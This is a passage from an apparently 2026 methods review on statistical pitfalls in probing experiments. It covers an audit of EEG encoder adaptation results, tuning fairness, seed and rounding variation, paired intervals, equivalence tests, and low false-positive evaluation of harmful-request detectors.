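| Reconstruction layer | 83.29 | 65.36 |

On average, reading the encoder output adds 15.24 points and turning dropout off adds 11.40. The interaction is about −13 points, a magnitude between those two averages. Reading the wrong layer lowers the result by 8.7 points when dropout is off and by 21.8 when it is on. A researcher who fixed only one fault would have seen a big improvement and might have stopped there.

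The apparent benefit of adaptation depended on the same two faults. When CBraMod started from its pretrained weights, adaptation added 8.67 points with both faults present, 2.06 with only the wrong-layer fault, 0.40 with only the dropout fault and 0.01 with neither. Adaptation also retrains the reconstruction layer, so it can improve what the faulty probe reads without improving the encoder.

With pretrained weights and a correct probe, adaptation changed BIOT's score by −0.6 points (95% interval −3.8 to +2.6) and CBraMod's by +0.01 (95% interval −0.02 to +0.04). CBraMod scored 92.00 without adaptation, well above the 83.67 that Dani and Liebe had reported with adaptation.

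### Two test patients

The original test set contained 16,964 ten-second windows of EEG from only two patients. Unusually, a window counted as a seizure only if a seizure started or ended inside it, so windows from the middle of a seizure had negative labels. Of the 252 positive windows, 206 were extra windows that overlapped others. Johny and Sankoorikal found that at least 14 papers use this test set, including the ones that introduced BIOT and CBraMod.

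They built a new test with corrected labels and five splits, or rotations, each holding out a different group of four or five patients. They did the same with Siena, a second dataset with 14 patients.

On the original two patients, adapted BIOT scored 35.8 points higher with random starting weights than with pretrained ones (95% interval over five seeds, 33.0 to 38.5). But across the five rotations, the advantage was 0.2 points (interval, −16.8 to +17.1). Correcting the training labels alone left an advantage of 30.9 points, while changing the patients alone turned it into a deficit of 2.8 points, so the choice of patients accounted for nearly all of the original advantage.

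### The same search for every arm

On the new splits, adaptation still seemed to help BIOT, by 1.9 points on CHB-MIT and 9.2 on Siena. Every probe in this comparison used the same learning rate and 10 passes over the data. As with untrained controls, settings that suit one representation may not suit another, so the comparison may not be fair.

Many of the BIOT probes had not finished learning. In 58 of 90 runs, the best validation score came in the final pass. Johny and Sankoorikal therefore searched over learning rates and regularization strengths for every arm, using the validation set to choose the settings and the stopping point. The table gives BIOT's gain from adaptation, in AUROC points, before and after this tuning. The encoders are the same in every column.

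| Test | Fixed settings | 16 settings, up to 200 passes | 30 settings, up to 500 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHB-MIT, five rotations | +1.9 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Siena, five rotations | +9.2 | +0.2 | +1.7 |
| Siena with filtered signals | +4.1 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Original patients, inputs scaled as in pretraining | +8.8 | +0.9 | +0.6 |

Tuning raised unadapted BIOT's score on Siena from 51.3 to 73.6. It also reduced the gains from two larger amounts of adaptation on Siena, from more than 21 points with fixed settings to 2.4 and 3.1. The encoder already contained the information, and adaptation had mostly made it easier for a poorly trained probe to learn.

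A fair comparison therefore tunes every arm with the same search instead of giving them all the same settings. Tuning only the favoured arm can create a large gain by itself. Suppose 30 settings differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of them is on average about 4 points better than one picked at random, so a tuned arm would beat an otherwise identical untuned arm by that much.

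An equal search can still disadvantage an arm whose best settings lie outside the search range. In the audit, 864 of the 1,010 chosen settings were at an edge of the range, such as the highest learning rate. Johny and Sankoorikal then fitted logistic regressions to convergence for BIOT in two of the test settings. A regularized logistic regression has a single best solution for a given regularization strength, so once it converges, the learning rate and number of passes don't affect the result. None of the eight comparisons showed an improvement, though the widest interval still allowed a gain of 10.8 points.

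### Adaptation on noise

Adaptation could also improve a score without teaching the encoder anything about EEG, because any change to the weights alters the scale and arrangement of the activations. To test for this, Johny and Sankoorikal adapted the same block on random noise that matched the mean and standard deviation of each EEG channel.

On Siena with fixed probe settings, adapting BIOT on noise produced 7.6 points of the 9.2-point gain, so most of the gain didn't require any brain activity. With tuned probes, none of the 14 comparisons between adaptation on EEG and on noise met the study's standard for a gain, which was an average above 3 points with a 95% interval that excluded zero.

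Like shuffled labels for an auxiliary head, the noise control for adaptation keeps the extra training but removes its content. It costs about as much to run as the arm it checks. The audit's computing bill was about $4,856, which is modest for a study with this many arms but only possible because the models are small.

### Seeds and data splits

An interval reflects only the factors that the researchers varied. Repeating an experiment with new random seeds shows how much the result varies between training runs on the same data, while using new splits shows how much it depends on which examples, or which patients, are in the test set. The interval across seeds for BIOT's random weights was narrow because every run used the same two people.

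Retraining the head usually changes the score less than retraining the backbone. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) probes models of small artificial worlds such as the board game Othello. Refitting the linear probe with new seeds and held-out sets moved its score by at most 0.0007. Scores varied more between models trained from different seeds, with standard deviations of up to 0.004.

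The random seed can change which method wins. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trained variants of sparse autoencoders with three seeds each. On 25 of 34 benchmark metrics, the winning variant was not the same for all three seeds.

Resampling the test items is a common way to compute uncertainty intervals, but it misses variation between training seeds because it keeps the trained models fixed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) subtracts scores of separately trained models, so it adds a term for this variation to its intervals. Where it has only one run of a model, it uses the estimate from similar models with several runs.

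Researchers should also check what a seed controls. In each of the three repeat runs in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, one seed sets both the data split and the probe's starting weights. The spread across runs is a fair measure of how much the whole procedure varies, but it can't show whether the split or the starting weights contribute more.

### Rounding errors

Scores can change even when the weights, data and seeds are fixed. Computers round each sum, so the result can depend on the order in which a chip adds the numbers. That order can change with the number of requests the chip processes together, so the same prompt can produce slightly different activations in batches of different sizes.

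*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how changing the batch size and the number format (32-bit or one of two 16-bit formats) affected 768 probes. The probes used activations from three models to classify film reviews and detect spam.

| Where the probe reads | Average change in accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.04 points | 0.08% |
| 5th generated token | 0.18 points | 0.87% |
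| 20th generated token | 0.31 points | 2.76% |

Most of the changes don't show up in accuracy because roughly as many verdicts switch in one direction as in the other. The changes in the last two rows come mainly from differences in the generated text. A rounding error can lead the model to choose a different word, and everything after that word may differ too. At the 20th token, 0.15% of verdicts changed when the recorded tokens matched in both runs, compared with 12.87% when they differed. In 32-bit format, changing the batch size alone altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

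At the prompt, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 points. Khatri trained each probe with only one seed, so we can't tell how this compares with ordinary variation between seeds. The two tasks are also easy, and a safety probe with a strict threshold and more borderline cases could be more sensitive.

When several heads share a backbone, researchers can save the activations once and train every head on the same copy. When the backbones differ, researchers should use the same number format and batch size for every arm, and run each arm on the same saved text instead of having it generate its own.

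### Paired intervals

Test sets differ in difficulty, and this affects all arms. Comparing two arms on the same split removes much of that shared variation. Suppose two heads get these AUROCs on five splits:

| Split | Head A | Head B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

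Head A is better by 0.02 on average. If the researcher ignores the pairing, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.06 to +0.10. An interval computed from the last column is narrower, from 0.008 to 0.032, because head A's advantage is similar on easy and hard splits.

Even the paired interval is too narrow if the five splits reuse the same data. When each split trains on most of the examples, the training sets overlap and the five differences are not independent. Nadeau and Bengio proposed a correction in 2003. If s² is the variance of the differences over J splits, the ordinary squared standard error is s²/J, and the corrected one is

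s² · (1/J + n_test / n_train)

where n_test and n_train are the sizes of the test and training sets. In the audit's Siena splits, J was 5 and the ratio was 0.347, so the correction makes intervals about 65% wider. With tuned probes, BIOT's gain of 1.7 points on Siena had an ordinary interval from +0.1 to +3.3 and a corrected one from −1.0 to +4.4. The evidence for a gain disappears once the interval allows for the overlap.

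### Showing that two arms are equal

Researchers need an equivalence test to claim that two arms perform equally well. An interval that includes zero isn't enough, because a small or noisy experiment will nearly always produce one.

*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) explains the usual method, two one-sided tests. Before the experiment, the researchers choose a margin δ, the smallest difference that would matter. They then try to reject two hypotheses, that the true difference is −δ or lower and that it is +δ or higher. If they reject both at the 5% level, they conclude that the difference lies within the margin. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

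The audit used a margin of 3 points. On the original patients with fixed settings, CBraMod's gain of 0.01 easily passed the test. BIOT's gain of −0.6 did not, because its 90% interval ran from about −3.1 to +1.9, just past the margin. For BIOT, that experiment therefore rules out the reported 36-point gain but not a 3-point loss.

Johny and Sankoorikal compared adapted and unadapted encoders in 18 cases, using tuned probes. After they corrected for overlapping splits, 12 comparisons showed equivalence within 3 points, and the other six were unresolved. The largest estimate was a gain of 5.7 points, with an interval from −1.0 to +12.3. The number showing equivalence depends on the margin, which they chose for the analysis and not for its medical importance. Only six comparisons show equivalence with a margin of 2 points, and only two with a margin of 1 point.

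Retraining all of BIOT instead of just its last block raised its score by 9.8 points on the CHB-MIT rotations, but the corrected interval included zero and the researchers didn't repeat this with tuned probes. They had no access to the data behind Dani and Liebe's results on two other datasets, although the released code has the same loading fault for those datasets. They chose the corrected probe after seeing some of the results, so they had not fully fixed their analysis in advance.

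Researchers can also base an equivalence margin on differences they already treat as unimportant. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* tests whether MLP and linear probes are equivalent across ten models, using a margin of 0.03, twice the 0.015 difference it tolerates between a model's best layers. It averages over seeds within each model before computing the interval, so each model counts as one observation, however many seeds it has.

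### Differences hidden near the ceiling

Two arms can also look equivalent because both score near the limit of the measure. This limit can affect interactions too. In the two-by-two example, the strong head could add at most 0.15 to the pretrained backbone's AUROC of 0.85, but up to 0.40 to the random backbone's 0.60, so part of the −0.10 interaction may come from the limit.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compared three ways of finding a direction in activation space that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Each method used 100 examples per class, and its scores are averaged over 12 small language models. The table also includes two separate safety classifiers tested on the same requests.

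| Detector | AUROC | Harmful requests caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direction optimized for ranking | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Difference between class averages | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Angle from a learned direction | 0.962 | 60.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.939 | 30.4% |

The first two methods differ by only 0.007 in AUROC, but the first catches 9 percentage points more of the harmful requests. All three directions could pass an equivalence test on AUROC with a margin of 0.03, although the best catches 19 percentage points more of these requests than the worst. The margin therefore has to suit the measure that matters in use.

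The same thing happens when the backbone changes. A direction found on the base version of Gemma 3 had an AUROC of 0.922 on the instruction-tuned version, compared with 0.979 for a direction fitted to that version. At a 1% false-positive rate, the transferred direction caught 17.5% of harmful requests, while the fitted one caught 75.1%.

Measuring at a low false-positive rate reveals these differences but makes the score noisier. Llorente-Saguer's test set had 750 harmless requests, so the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate depended on the seven or eight that scored highest. A few unusual requests could move it noticeably. At a rate of 0.1%, the same test set would allow less than one false positive, and a developer would need about 10,000 harmless requests to base the threshold on ten false positives.
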